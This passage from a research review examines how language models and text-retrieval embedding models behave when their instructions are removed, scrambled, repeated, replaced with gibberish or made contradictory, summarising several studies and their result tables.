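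These scores are lower than a model would get by guessing among the allowed answers, so it must mostly have printed something else, perhaps because it followed the wrong definition or because it no longer had the names of the labels. The experiment therefore combines the effects of losing the right definition and losing the label names, and exact-match scoring can't distinguish an answer that follows the wrong definition from nonsense.

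Gu and colleagues conclude that a random definition with correct examples mostly works better than a correct definition alone, but this holds for only three of the six categories scored by exact match (the five in the table and one on pronouns and other references). For entailment, the correct definition alone scored 40.1%, and the random definition with correct examples scored 28.3%. Worked examples helped greatly, but they did not always make up for a misleading definition.

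The 11-billion-parameter model was no more robust to the wrong definition. With two examples in the prompt, its score fell by an average of 15.3 points over the six categories, and the smaller model's fell by 12.5. But milder damage, such as deleting or replacing five to ten words, usually had small effects on both models when the prompt included examples.

A correct instruction doesn't guarantee success on an unseen task either. Gu and colleagues also tested the models on 24 tasks with short prompts, averaging about 11 words, and no examples. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the correct plural of a noun 0.8% of the time, and the larger model 55.0%. On adding two numbers, they scored 0% and 11.4%. The short prompts were very different from the paragraph-long definitions in the training data, and many of the tasks were of a new kind, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores more.

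### Instructions for a task the model has practised

Models that have practised a single task give very different results. In sequence labelling, a model labels words or phrases in a text, such as the names of people and places. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned a separate model for each of four such tasks, so no model had to determine which task to perform.

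Their main results show how much less a practised model depends on help from the prompt. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with a normal instruction in each prompt. F1 falls when the model misses phrases or marks them wrongly.

| Task | Not tuned on the task, no examples | Not tuned, ten examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
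| Names | 16.2 | 54.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Aspects of an argument | 0.0 | 11.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| Details in customer requests | 2.1 | 21.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Roles such as who did what | 0.5 | 24.3 | 83.9 | 70.4 |

Adding ten examples to the prompt raised the score for names by 38.4 points for the model that hadn't practised the task, and by 0.2 for the one that had. On the last task, the examples lowered the tuned model's score. Dukić and colleagues think the prompt had become too long, since the instruction alone had to list 27 labels. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the untuned model had already been adapted to conversation, while the tuned one started from the plain pretrained version.

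In an experiment that also appears in Dukić's thesis, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, they trained Mistral and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma without any instruction. They then tested the models with the normal instruction, the same instruction with its tokens in random order, or an unrelated snippet of text. If the models needed the instruction's meaning, only the normal version should have helped.

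Adding an instruction considerably lowered the performance of models trained and tested without worked examples. Performance fell less for models trained with examples, and the gap between them and models given instructions in both training and testing narrowed as the number of examples grew. Dukić and colleagues report similar performance with the different instructions and with none, and conclude that instructions are largely unnecessary for these tasks.

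The experiment only added text, so the harm cannot come from lost information. The models had just never seen an instruction in that position. A fixed pattern that included the label names also restricted the answers, so the instruction didn't have to supply those names either. The redundancy argument predicts this result for a practised task, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model trained with normal instructions would do if those instructions were scrambled.

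Few experiments run the same instruction ablation on both seen and unseen tasks. In the closest one, Yin and colleagues removed the lists of labels from task definitions. This hurt performance only when the labels were new, as one would expect if the list is redundant for a model that has already learned the labels. But all the test tasks were new, so only the labels could be "seen". Familiar labels still needed their explanations because a word like "yes", like the shared film review, is linked to several tasks in training, and the explanation has to specify which one applies.

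A direct test could train a model to judge the sentiment of film reviews, but not on the topic task, and then break the instructions for both tasks in the same way. Researchers would need to report how often the model answers the topic question with a sentiment, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has fallen back on sentiment or is confused.

### Whether repeating an instruction adds evidence

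If a prompt has to identify a new task, stating the instruction several times might seem to make it clearer. Tong and colleagues examine this by treating the model as an ideal reasoner that weighs the possible tasks by their probability. For a prompt with one instruction and *N* worked examples, the weight of each task depends on

*p*(prompt | task) = *p*(instruction | task) × *p*(new input | task) × ∏ *p*(example<sub>*n*</sub> | task)

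where ∏ means that the probabilities of all the examples are multiplied together. If someone chooses an instruction once and pastes it beside every example, the formula stays the same. The copies were certain to match the original, so they add no evidence. If someone chooses a new wording for each example, independently of the others, each wording contributes its own factor.

Suppose a wording has a probability of 0.65 under addition and 0.175 under subtraction, and the two tasks start out equally likely. Seeing the wording once makes addition 3.7 times as likely as subtraction. Seeing ten copies of it leaves the odds at 3.7 to 1. Two independently chosen wordings with the same probabilities give 3.7 × 3.7, or about 13.8 to 1, and three give about 51 to 1.

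It is important that the descriptions of a task are independent. Ten descriptions provide about ten pieces of evidence if ten people each write one in their own words, but little more than one if a program paraphrases them all from a single description, because any mistake in the original will turn up in every paraphrase.

The theory also predicts that one wrong instruction counts against the right task by a fixed amount, however often it is repeated, while every informative example adds evidence for the right task. The error then shrinks roughly as *e*<sup>−α*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of examples and α is the evidence from each, apart from a remainder that depends on how far the real model departs from the ideal one. If every example comes with a different wrong instruction, the evidence against the right task grows too, and more examples may not help.

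An experiment with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 is broadly consistent with this. The examples were additions of three-digit numbers with correct sums, but with the plus sign replaced. When every example had a multiplication sign instead, the model's confidence in the right digits fluctuated at first and settled as the number of examples rose towards 50. When the sign changed at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, the confidence remained erratic. The experiment used a single fixed question, so it is mainly an illustration.

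Tong and colleagues also trained very small models to see whether they would learn to discount copies. The tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Every worked example was "0, 0 → 0", which fits all three tasks, so only the instructions, which were short lists of numbers instead of words, identified the task. The researchers varied how many places held an instruction and how many different instructions filled those places. They then measured how much more the model favoured subtraction when the instructions indicated subtraction instead of addition.

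Each additional distinct instruction moved the preference by an estimated 0.00123 natural-log units in models trained only on independent instructions, and by 0.00033 in models trained on a mixture of independent instructions and copies. In models trained only on copies, the estimate was 0.00003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether varied instructions count as several pieces of evidence therefore depends on whether the repeated instructions in training were copies or independent.

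However, the evidence is weaker than Tong and colleagues suggest. Under the probabilities they set, each distinct instruction would shift an ideal reasoner's preference by about 2.6. The models trained on the mixture shifted in the same direction, but only about 1/8,000 as far. The study also found no significant effect of adding copies, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect ten times as large as that of distinct instructions.

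Gu and colleagues tried a simpler kind of repetition by duplicating one random sentence of each definition. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, this lowered the average score over the six exact-match categories from 39.8% to 37.9% without examples and from 52.6% to 51.9% with them. As the theory predicts, the copies did not help the model identify the task, though the definition was already complete without them.

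### When an unseen task can be guessed

A model may manage without the instruction even for a task it has never practised. A passage followed by a question and four lettered options hardly needs explaining, even if the subject is new. Kung and Peng's guessing baseline used only the allowed answers, and a model that also recognised how a question usually relates to its options could do much better.

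On unseen tasks, wrong definitions reduced T5's scores to almost nothing in Gu and colleagues' tests, but wrong instructions lowered Flan-T5's score by only 3.1 points in Sun and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts, scoring and training help explain the gap. In Gu and colleagues' tests without examples, the definition was often the only part of the prompt that named the labels. Sun and colleagues' prompts usually kept the list of options, and their scoring allowed no other answer. Flan-T5 had also been trained on many more kinds of question than T5.

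Sometimes the scoring overstates how well a model has guessed its task. Without examples, T5 scored 83.1 out of 100 for correcting grammar with a normal definition and 71.1 with a shuffled one, a much smaller loss than on entailment. A mistake in a sentence may suggest that the task is to correct it. But the score measures overlap with the correct sentence, and a faulty sentence returned unchanged would already share most of its words.

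## Later chat models given nonsense questions or contradictory commands

The best-known results on broken instructions come from models of 11 billion parameters or fewer. Many later models carry out a command even when it conflicts with a familiar task, but size explains only part of this improvement. Researchers have hardly tested the largest models with instructions that are meaningless or belong to another task.

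### Sentence patterns as surface cues

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text and can stay the same when the words change. "Where is Paris located?", for example, follows the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training data share that pattern, a model might learn to treat it as a sign of geography. In the paper's opening example, a model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

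Shaib and colleagues built a training set of facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what a person's occupation is, to control what a model could learn. Each kind of fact had its own deliberately vague template. The country template for Catalonia reads "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model has to add "Spain". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact.

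They then changed the words of the templates. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest models. "Own" templates belonged to the kind of fact being tested, and "other" templates belonged to a different kind.

| Change | Wording after the subject | 1B, own | 1B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
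| Synonyms | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Opposites | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | (a new sentence pattern that keeps "fundamental association") | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

Using another fact's template cut accuracy by about half, but the experiment's design made part of this drop inevitable. The templates are so vague that a model can learn only from training which question each one represents. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as wrong because the expected answer was Spain, but in training that template had stood for the kind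 of thing a subject is, so "province" was a sensible reply.

The result for opposites is also weaker evidence than it looks for Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that syntax can override meaning. Accuracy fell by three points at most, but "lack a superficial detachment" reverses both the verb and the noun. The two changes roughly cancel out, so the phrase still describes a connection.

Random words test the pattern more cleanly because they keep little besides the parts of speech. With them, accuracy fell to 24% or less with the right template, no better than with the wrong one. OLMo-2 must therefore have needed familiar or related words, not just the pattern. The paraphrase results support this, since the 13-billion-parameter model still scored 84% when the pattern changed but the key words stayed.

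### Looking for the same cue in finished chat models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using templates from a later version of the FLAN data. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. They didn't know which templates each model had learned to connect with which tweets, so they tried every tweet with every template. They called a combination "in-domain" if the model answered correctly and "cross-domain" if it didn't. They left out tweets that a model got right under every template. Then they changed the words of the templates as before and compared the two groups.

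The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group, with the in-domain figure first.

| Model | Synonyms | Opposites | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 85, 48 | 46, 33 | 15, 14 | 59, 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33, 33 | 67, 22 | 83, 56 | 50, 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69, 36 | 50, 14 | 50, 50 | 75, 57 |

Dependence on sentence patterns is only one possible explanation for GPT-4o's fall from 69% to 36% with synonyms, because the cross-domain group consists of combinations that the model had already got wrong. If a model gets a request wrong, it will probably also get a version with synonyms wrong, whatever the cause. The gap shows that GPT-4o's errors persist when the words change slightly.

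The samples also seem to have been very small. Llama 4's in-domain scores are all multiples of one sixth and GPT-4o's are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the groups may have contained as few as six prompts for Llama 4 and sixteen for GPT-4o. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o's in-domain score was 44% with synonyms and 89% with either opposites or random words. Reliance on sentence patterns would not produce that order. Llama 4 scored about the same in both groups on this task, with 84% and 81% for synonyms. Shaib and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the items, but a model that worked out the task from the two sentences would also score about the same in both groups.

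They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these datasets. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o-mini stated what the attitude was. It did the same in all three replies that Shaib and colleagues sampled at random. Flan-T5 similarly sometimes overlooked a single "not" in a familiar sentence.

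### Commands to give something other than the right answer

Commands that conflict with the usual task give clearer evidence. In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested such commands on five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, using three datasets for each task, with written reasoning switched off.

The table shows one dataset per task. "Normal" is the percentage of items the model got right under an ordinary instruction. "Kept" is the percentage of those items on which it still gave the original answer when told to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the result.

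| Parameters | Science questions, normal | Science questions, kept | Film reviews, normal | Film reviews, kept | Arithmetic, normal | Arithmetic, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 80.3 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 91.7 | 36.1 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 94.5 | 20.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
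| 27 billion | 97.5 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

The two smallest models could often do the ordinary task but rarely did anything else. The largest nearly always obeyed on the science questions. Its figure was 0.5%, whereas answering at random would give 25%, because Farajidizaji and Raina restricted the output to the four option letters.

The 9-billion-parameter model averages close to chance on both science questions and film reviews, but its results vary widely between wordings, as they do on financial news.

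For arithmetic, a low figure doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, because a model that prints an unrelated number also fails to give the original answer. The study didn't measure how often a model returned exactly double the original answer. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems under the ordinary instruction, so its 21.5% is based on very few cases.

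Batorski and colleagues compared the unrelated prompts found by their search program with blunter commands. On school maths problems, they told models always to output a number smaller than 10. Three models with 0.8, 1 and 7 billion parameters did so 21.8%, 22.7% and 40.5% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did so 78.0% of the time. When told always to pick a prime number, the three smaller models did so 13% to 17% of the time and the largest did so 65.7% of the time. Some of the problems have correct answers that are small or prime, so the smaller models may hardly have responded to the commands.

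Both teams told models to answer questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, incorrectly. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still gave the right answer 47.1% of the time in Farajidizaji and Raina's tests and 36.6% in Batorski and colleagues'. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 1.7% and 8.0%. The rates depend on the prompt, but the larger model followed the instruction more often in both studies.

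### The effect of written reasoning

Model size matters less in a comparison that includes reasoning models. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, that conflict with habits models learn from typical training data. Some ask for code without comments, and 93 of the English requests ask for deliberately incorrect answers. Other language models judged the replies.

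The table shows how often related models with and without written reasoning complied with the English requests for incorrect answers, in per cent.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 14.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 33.0 | 73.1 |

The reasoning versions scored 37 to 43 points higher. Increasing Qwen3 from 30 to 235 billion parameters raised its score by less than eight points without reasoning and by one point with it. The reasoning versions may score higher because they can write down the correct answer before picking a different one. But developers also train the two versions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

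Among the leading commercial models at the time, o3-mini complied in 93.9% of cases, Claude 4 Opus in 90.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 86.0% and GPT-5 in 75.3%, all with reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini also used reasoning but complied in only 56.3%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, complied in 30.8%.

These results seem to conflict with those for Qwen3.5, where a 27-billion-parameter model obeyed almost perfectly without reasoning. The test formats could explain some of the difference. Farajidizaji and Raina allowed only a single letter or label, so a model could not add the correct answer or explain itself. *Inverse IFEval* lets a model write freely, which gives it more opportunities to return to its usual behaviour. Qwen3.5 is also a newer model family.

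An earlier study shows that written reasoning isn't always enough. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a question and then alter the answer, for instance by spelling it backwards or, if it was a number, adding one. All the models reasoned in writing first. GPT-4o scored 51.6% overall, and the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 scored 17.8%, 35.0% and 43.7%. Two computer scientists who tried 75 of the instructions got 94.7% and 98.7% right.

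Larger models did better, but even the largest fell well short of people. A model can fail because it is unable to follow a command, not because it ignored it. For example, it may be unable to spell a phrase backwards because it processes text in tokens instead of letters. A more telling result is that instructions that should have had no effect lowered performance by 5% to 20%, and did so in models of every size. One such instruction was to write the answer in words if it was a number, when the answer wasn't a number.

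### Multiple-choice questions with no instruction

Removing the instruction shows how much of a task the model can infer. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, removed it from multiple-choice prompts that otherwise began "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." They also labelled the options with ordinary numbers or Roman numerals and changed the instruction to match. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all compressed to 4-bit precision to save memory.

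The table gives average results on MMLU. The first column of figures covers all 20 models, and the other two cover 17, leaving out the largest. For the last column, the prompt included the instruction and the option labels but not the text of the options.

| Labels | Accuracy with instruction, % | Change without instruction, points | Accuracy with empty options, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.1 | −1.9 | 23.3 |
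| Letters | 42.2 | −5.7 | 13.9 |
| Roman numerals | 32.6 | −10.8 | 13.0 |

With numbered options, the models lost less than two points without the instruction, so the instruction was almost redundant. The larger losses with letters and Roman numerals probably have more to do with the form of the answer than with the task. On the same questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 1.2 points with numbers, 32.5 with letters and 41.6 with Roman numerals.

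Lim and Lim marked an answer correct only if it was the exact label. Without the instruction, the prompt didn't specify that the model should give the label alone, so "A. Bladder" or "Bladder" would be a valid reply but would still be marked incorrect.

When the instruction was present, the differences between labels were at least partly due to models failing to follow it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals, so it could answer many of the questions but didn't give the answers in the requested form. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, the models printed an allowed label 98.8% of the time with numbers, 51.2% with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals. Many printed a number even when told to print a letter or Roman numeral. Adding three solved examples to the prompt produced no statistically significant improvement.

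Lim and Lim interpret the empty options as a test of whether a model follows instructions. They argue that a model that does should pick some label and so score about 25% by chance. Only the numbered version came close. But a model would score zero if it pointed out that none of the four blank options is correct, or if it ignored the blanks and answered the question in words. A person might well do either, so a score below chance isn't necessarily a sign of poor understanding.

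### Gibberish beside an intact question

Researchers have tested more recent models on meaningless text mainly by adding it to a proper question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of words made of random letters before benchmark questions. They mostly turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if a model didn't allow that.

Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but the averages concealed changes on individual questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, and gibberish swaps the two rates. Its average accuracy stays at 65%, although its performance on each question has changed by 50 points. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues calculated the change for each question *i*,

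Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = (accuracy with gibberish) − (accuracy without it),

and averaged the absolute values |Δ<sub>*i*</sub>|, so that gains and losses could not cancel out. They called the result instability. They also calculated the average loss on the 10% of questions where gibberish did the most harm. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, they sampled 20 answers per question in each condition and subtracted the change they would expect from chance variation alone.

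The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, with accuracy in per cent and the rest in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without gibberish | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

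The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so the gibberish didn't simply make the same questions harder for every model. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change somewhat more. When GPT-5.4 got worse on a question, it most often made a new calculation mistake.

Zhang and colleagues left the question intact, so their study isn't an instruction ablation, and the correct response was to ignore the gibberish. But their method exposes a weakness in the ablations that report only average accuracy. A model could score the same with a broken instruction as with a normal one and still answer many individual items differently.

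Batorski and colleagues put gibberish in the system prompt, which normally sets out how a model should behave. Their search program tried many strings of digits, punctuation and consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 55.2% with the gibberish selected by the search and 41.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 90 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

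The meaning of the words did matter, however, when the aim was to make this model always choose option A. Readable prompts with hints about coming first succeeded 99.7% of the time, a plain order to pick the first answer 92.2%, and the gibberish 56.7%.

### Questions that make no sense

None of these studies tests whether a frontier model answers, asks what the user meant or follows the words literally when the right instruction is replaced with random words or another task's instruction. The closest evidence comes from nonsense questions. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 contains 100 questions that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that look legitimate but mean nothing. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem or acceptance of the nonsense.

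The 2026 results vary widely between models. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back clearly on 91% of the questions, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48%, DeepSeek V3.2 on 13% and Mistral Large on 2%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time.

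Larger models do somewhat better on this benchmark, with major exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, far more than the Qwen model that outscored it by 65 points. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer, also found that scaling helped little. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter more here than its size.

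Extra reasoning didn't reliably help on BullshitBench, and it made several model families push back less often. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model tries to build an answer instead of questioning the request. This is conjecture, but it would fit *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning models were better at carrying out odd requests. The same training could make models better at obeying odd requests and worse at noticing senseless ones.

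The grading also favours a particular style of reply. Ashita Orbis' main objection in *BullshitBench v2*, a critique named after the benchmark, is that the scores mix up detecting nonsense with refusing to engage with it. As evidence, Orbis cites a correlation of 0.965 between a model's score and how often its grades match Claude Sonnet 4.6's. That figure proves little, because Sonnet 4.6 received the top grade on nearly every question, so any model that often matches it must also score highly.

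The objection is reasonable, though, because a model that points out the problem and then answers the question the user probably meant may get only partial credit, even if the user would find that reply the most helpful. The benchmark has no separate grade for asking what the user meant. For some models, the score depends heavily on whether partial pushback counts. Gostev, who publishes the *BullshitBench v2* data as petergpt, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. It pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions, pushed back partially on 39, and answered the other 27 as if they made sense. It therefore noticed something wrong in 73 questions, but passed only 34 if partial pushback counts as failure.

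## Text retrieval models given random keystrokes as an instruction

Researchers have rarely replaced a chat model's whole instruction with gibberish, but they have done so with text retrieval models, which find existing texts instead of writing new ones. For one of the strongest of these models, a string of random keystrokes ranked among the best instructions. The test offered the model only texts of the right kind, so the result is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

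### How an embedding model uses an instruction

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, so that texts with related content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To search a collection, the model computes a vector for every text in advance, then computes one for the query and returns the texts with the closest vectors.

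The right text to retrieve depends on the task. Someone who enters the question "Who sings the song 'Love Story'?" may want the answer or may want to know whether anyone has asked the same thing before. *One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Instructor, an early model that takes an instruction with each text, so it gives this question a different vector for each purpose.

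Instructor takes an instruction with each stored text as well as with the query. Later models typically add one only to the query, as in "Instruct: Retrieve the answer to the question. Query: ...". Each stored text then needs only one vector for all tasks, but the instruction can affect the results only by changing the query's vector.

In training, the model is given a query with one right text and several wrong ones, and learns to place the query closer to the right one. If the wrong texts are all about other subjects, the model can pick out the right one without the instruction. Su and colleagues found a related effect when they trained Instructor without instructions. Some of the training data paired texts of the same kind, such as two similar sentences, and some paired different kinds, such as a question and a document. Leaving out the instructions did harm when they trained on both types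 together, but not when they trained on either type alone.

### Fifty instructions, three of them gibberish

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested eight embedding models with 308 million to 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to match science questions with their answers (the ARCChallenge dataset) and English sentences with their translations into eight languages (the Tatoeba dataset). The researchers used 47 instructions for the questions and 51 for the translations. Some suited the task, while others were for a different task, such as sorting Reddit posts by topic or writing a creative story. Three were gibberish: "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm", a second string of random letters, and a row of punctuation marks.

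Seven of the instructions suited the science questions, so Myntti and colleagues counted how many of these were among each model's seven best. No model had more than four, and two had only one, which is what a random ranking would give on average. On the translation task, suitable instructions made up between 33% and 65% of the top places.

The keystroke string was among the instructions that gave the top results for Octen-Embedding-8B, the largest model and one of the best on the science questions. Only three of this model's seven best instructions suited the task. If "top results" means those seven, the model did better with the keystrokes than with at least four sensible requests for an answer.

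Suitable instructions still did better as a group. The paper's effect sizes imply that, on the science questions, a suitable instruction beat an unsuitable one in 77% of pairings for Octen-Embedding-8B, 72% to 91% for six other models, and 49% for EmbeddingGemma, the smallest. On translation, suitable instructions were significantly better for all eight models.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant instructions were also reasonable requests. For the science questions, "Find documents related to the topic" counted as irrelevant. For translation, "Retrieve semantically similar text" counted as irrelevant, but "Find a sentence that has similar meaning" counted as relevant. The random keystrokes avoid this problem, but there was only one string of them, used on a test where the models scored poorly. Even with its best instruction, Octen-Embedding-8B ranked the right answer first for only 14.9% of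 the questions.

Scores also vary considerably between sensible instructions. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models with about 40 suitable prompts for each of 11 datasets. The standard deviation between prompts was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, but reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and dataset. With that much variation, a meaningless string could outrank several good instructions by luck.

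### Why matching by topic was enough

The pool for the science questions contained only answers, so a model could find the right one by looking for the text closest in topic. This made the instruction to retrieve an answer redundant.

Myntti and colleagues measured how far an instruction moved a query. They called this displacement and calculated it as

displacement = 1 − cos(query with instruction, query alone),

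averaged over all the queries. On the science questions, seven of the eight models scored lower with instructions that moved the query further, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.85. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding, most of the suitable instructions even made the query less similar to its right answer. This does no harm if the query becomes less similar to the wrong answers too.

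A two-dimensional example shows how little the instruction had to contribute for the right answer to rank first. Suppose the question's vector points at 0°, the right answer's at 40° and the closest wrong answer's at 70°. The right answer ranks first until the query passes 55°, halfway between the two answers. An instruction can therefore turn the query 5° or 50° toward the answers, or 20° away from them, without changing the top result.

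If we add a paraphrase of the question at 10°, the right answer ranks first only when the query points between 25° and 55°. The instruction therefore has to turn the query by at least 25° in the right direction.

### Adding a paraphrase of each query

Myntti and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase every query and added the paraphrases to the pool of texts the models could return. A model that matched by meaning alone would now return the paraphrase, while one that followed the instruction would return the answer or the translation.

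The clearest result comes from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that was not part of the keystroke test. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4% of questions with the normal pool, but for only 1.4% with the paraphrases added. Pool size was not the main cause, because adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered the score only to 68.5%. With the paraphrases added, the right paragraph was still among the top five for 77.8% of questions, so the paraphrase had often pushed it down only a few places.

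The table shows how often, in per cent, each model ranked the right text first on the two original datasets. Each figure is for the model's best instruction and, for translation, its best language.

| Model | Science questions, normal | With paraphrases | Translation, normal | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 14.9 | 0.5 | 99.2 | 67.1 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 21.4 | 6.2 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
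| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 11.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5.9 | 0.7 | 97.7 | 50.0 |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b | 10.6 | 0.7 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 47.1 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 7.4 | 0.7 | 99.4 | 95.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 1.9 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 25.0 |

Two models, harrier-oss-v1-0.6b and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, kept nearly all of their translation scores. They did best with instructions that suited the task, which moved the queries further towards the translations. Both models have fewer than 600 million parameters, so size doesn't explain their success. They did as badly as most other models on the science questions with paraphrases, which suggests that they had learned to respond to requests for another language but not to requests for an answer. Myntti and colleagues suspect that training on a mixture of tasks gives models slightly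 more varied wrong texts for translation.

### Training with paraphrases as wrong answers

Myntti and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-Embedding on data in which the right text to retrieve depended on the instruction. They used each of about 75,000 SQuAD questions twice, once with an instruction to retrieve passages that answer the question, for which the right text was the Wikipedia paragraph, and once with an instruction to retrieve equivalent questions, for which it was a paraphrase. Each example also had eight wrong texts. These were chosen at random, except that in half of the examples one of them was the text that was right under the other instruction. They trained a second model in the same way on translations.

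The table shows how often the right text ranked first, as a percentage. The translation figures are averages over the eight languages.

| Test pool | SQuAD, before | SQuAD, after | Translation, before | Translation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.4 | 70.6 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Unrelated queries added | 68.5 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 83.3 |
| Paraphrases added | 1.4 | 47.0 | 10.2 | 56.9 |

Most of the improvement came in the first third of training. Training on the same data without the paraphrases as wrong texts did not improve scores on the paraphrase test, so extra practice at the task did not cause the improvement. Scores on 41 other embedding tasks changed little.

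It is less clear how much of the instruction the model learned to use. In SQuAD, the right text is always a paragraph and the paraphrase is always a question, so the model may have learned only to prefer paragraphs when the instruction mentions passages. The training barely helped on the science questions, where the success rate with paraphrases rose from 0.0% to 0.3%. But even with the normal pool, the model had ranked the right answer first for only 5.9% of those questions, so the training had little room to help.

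Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, used a similar method for more detailed instructions. They took a query with one document that satisfied its instruction and one that did not, and had a language model write a new instruction that only the second document satisfied. With the same amount of training data, this raised a 305-million-parameter model's score for adjusting its rankings to the instruction from 5.21 to 7.57. A model that ignores the instruction scores 0. In another comparison, half of the training examples had no instructions, and the model's rankings moved in the wrong direction on two other tests.

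### Why TART lost accuracy under wrong instructions

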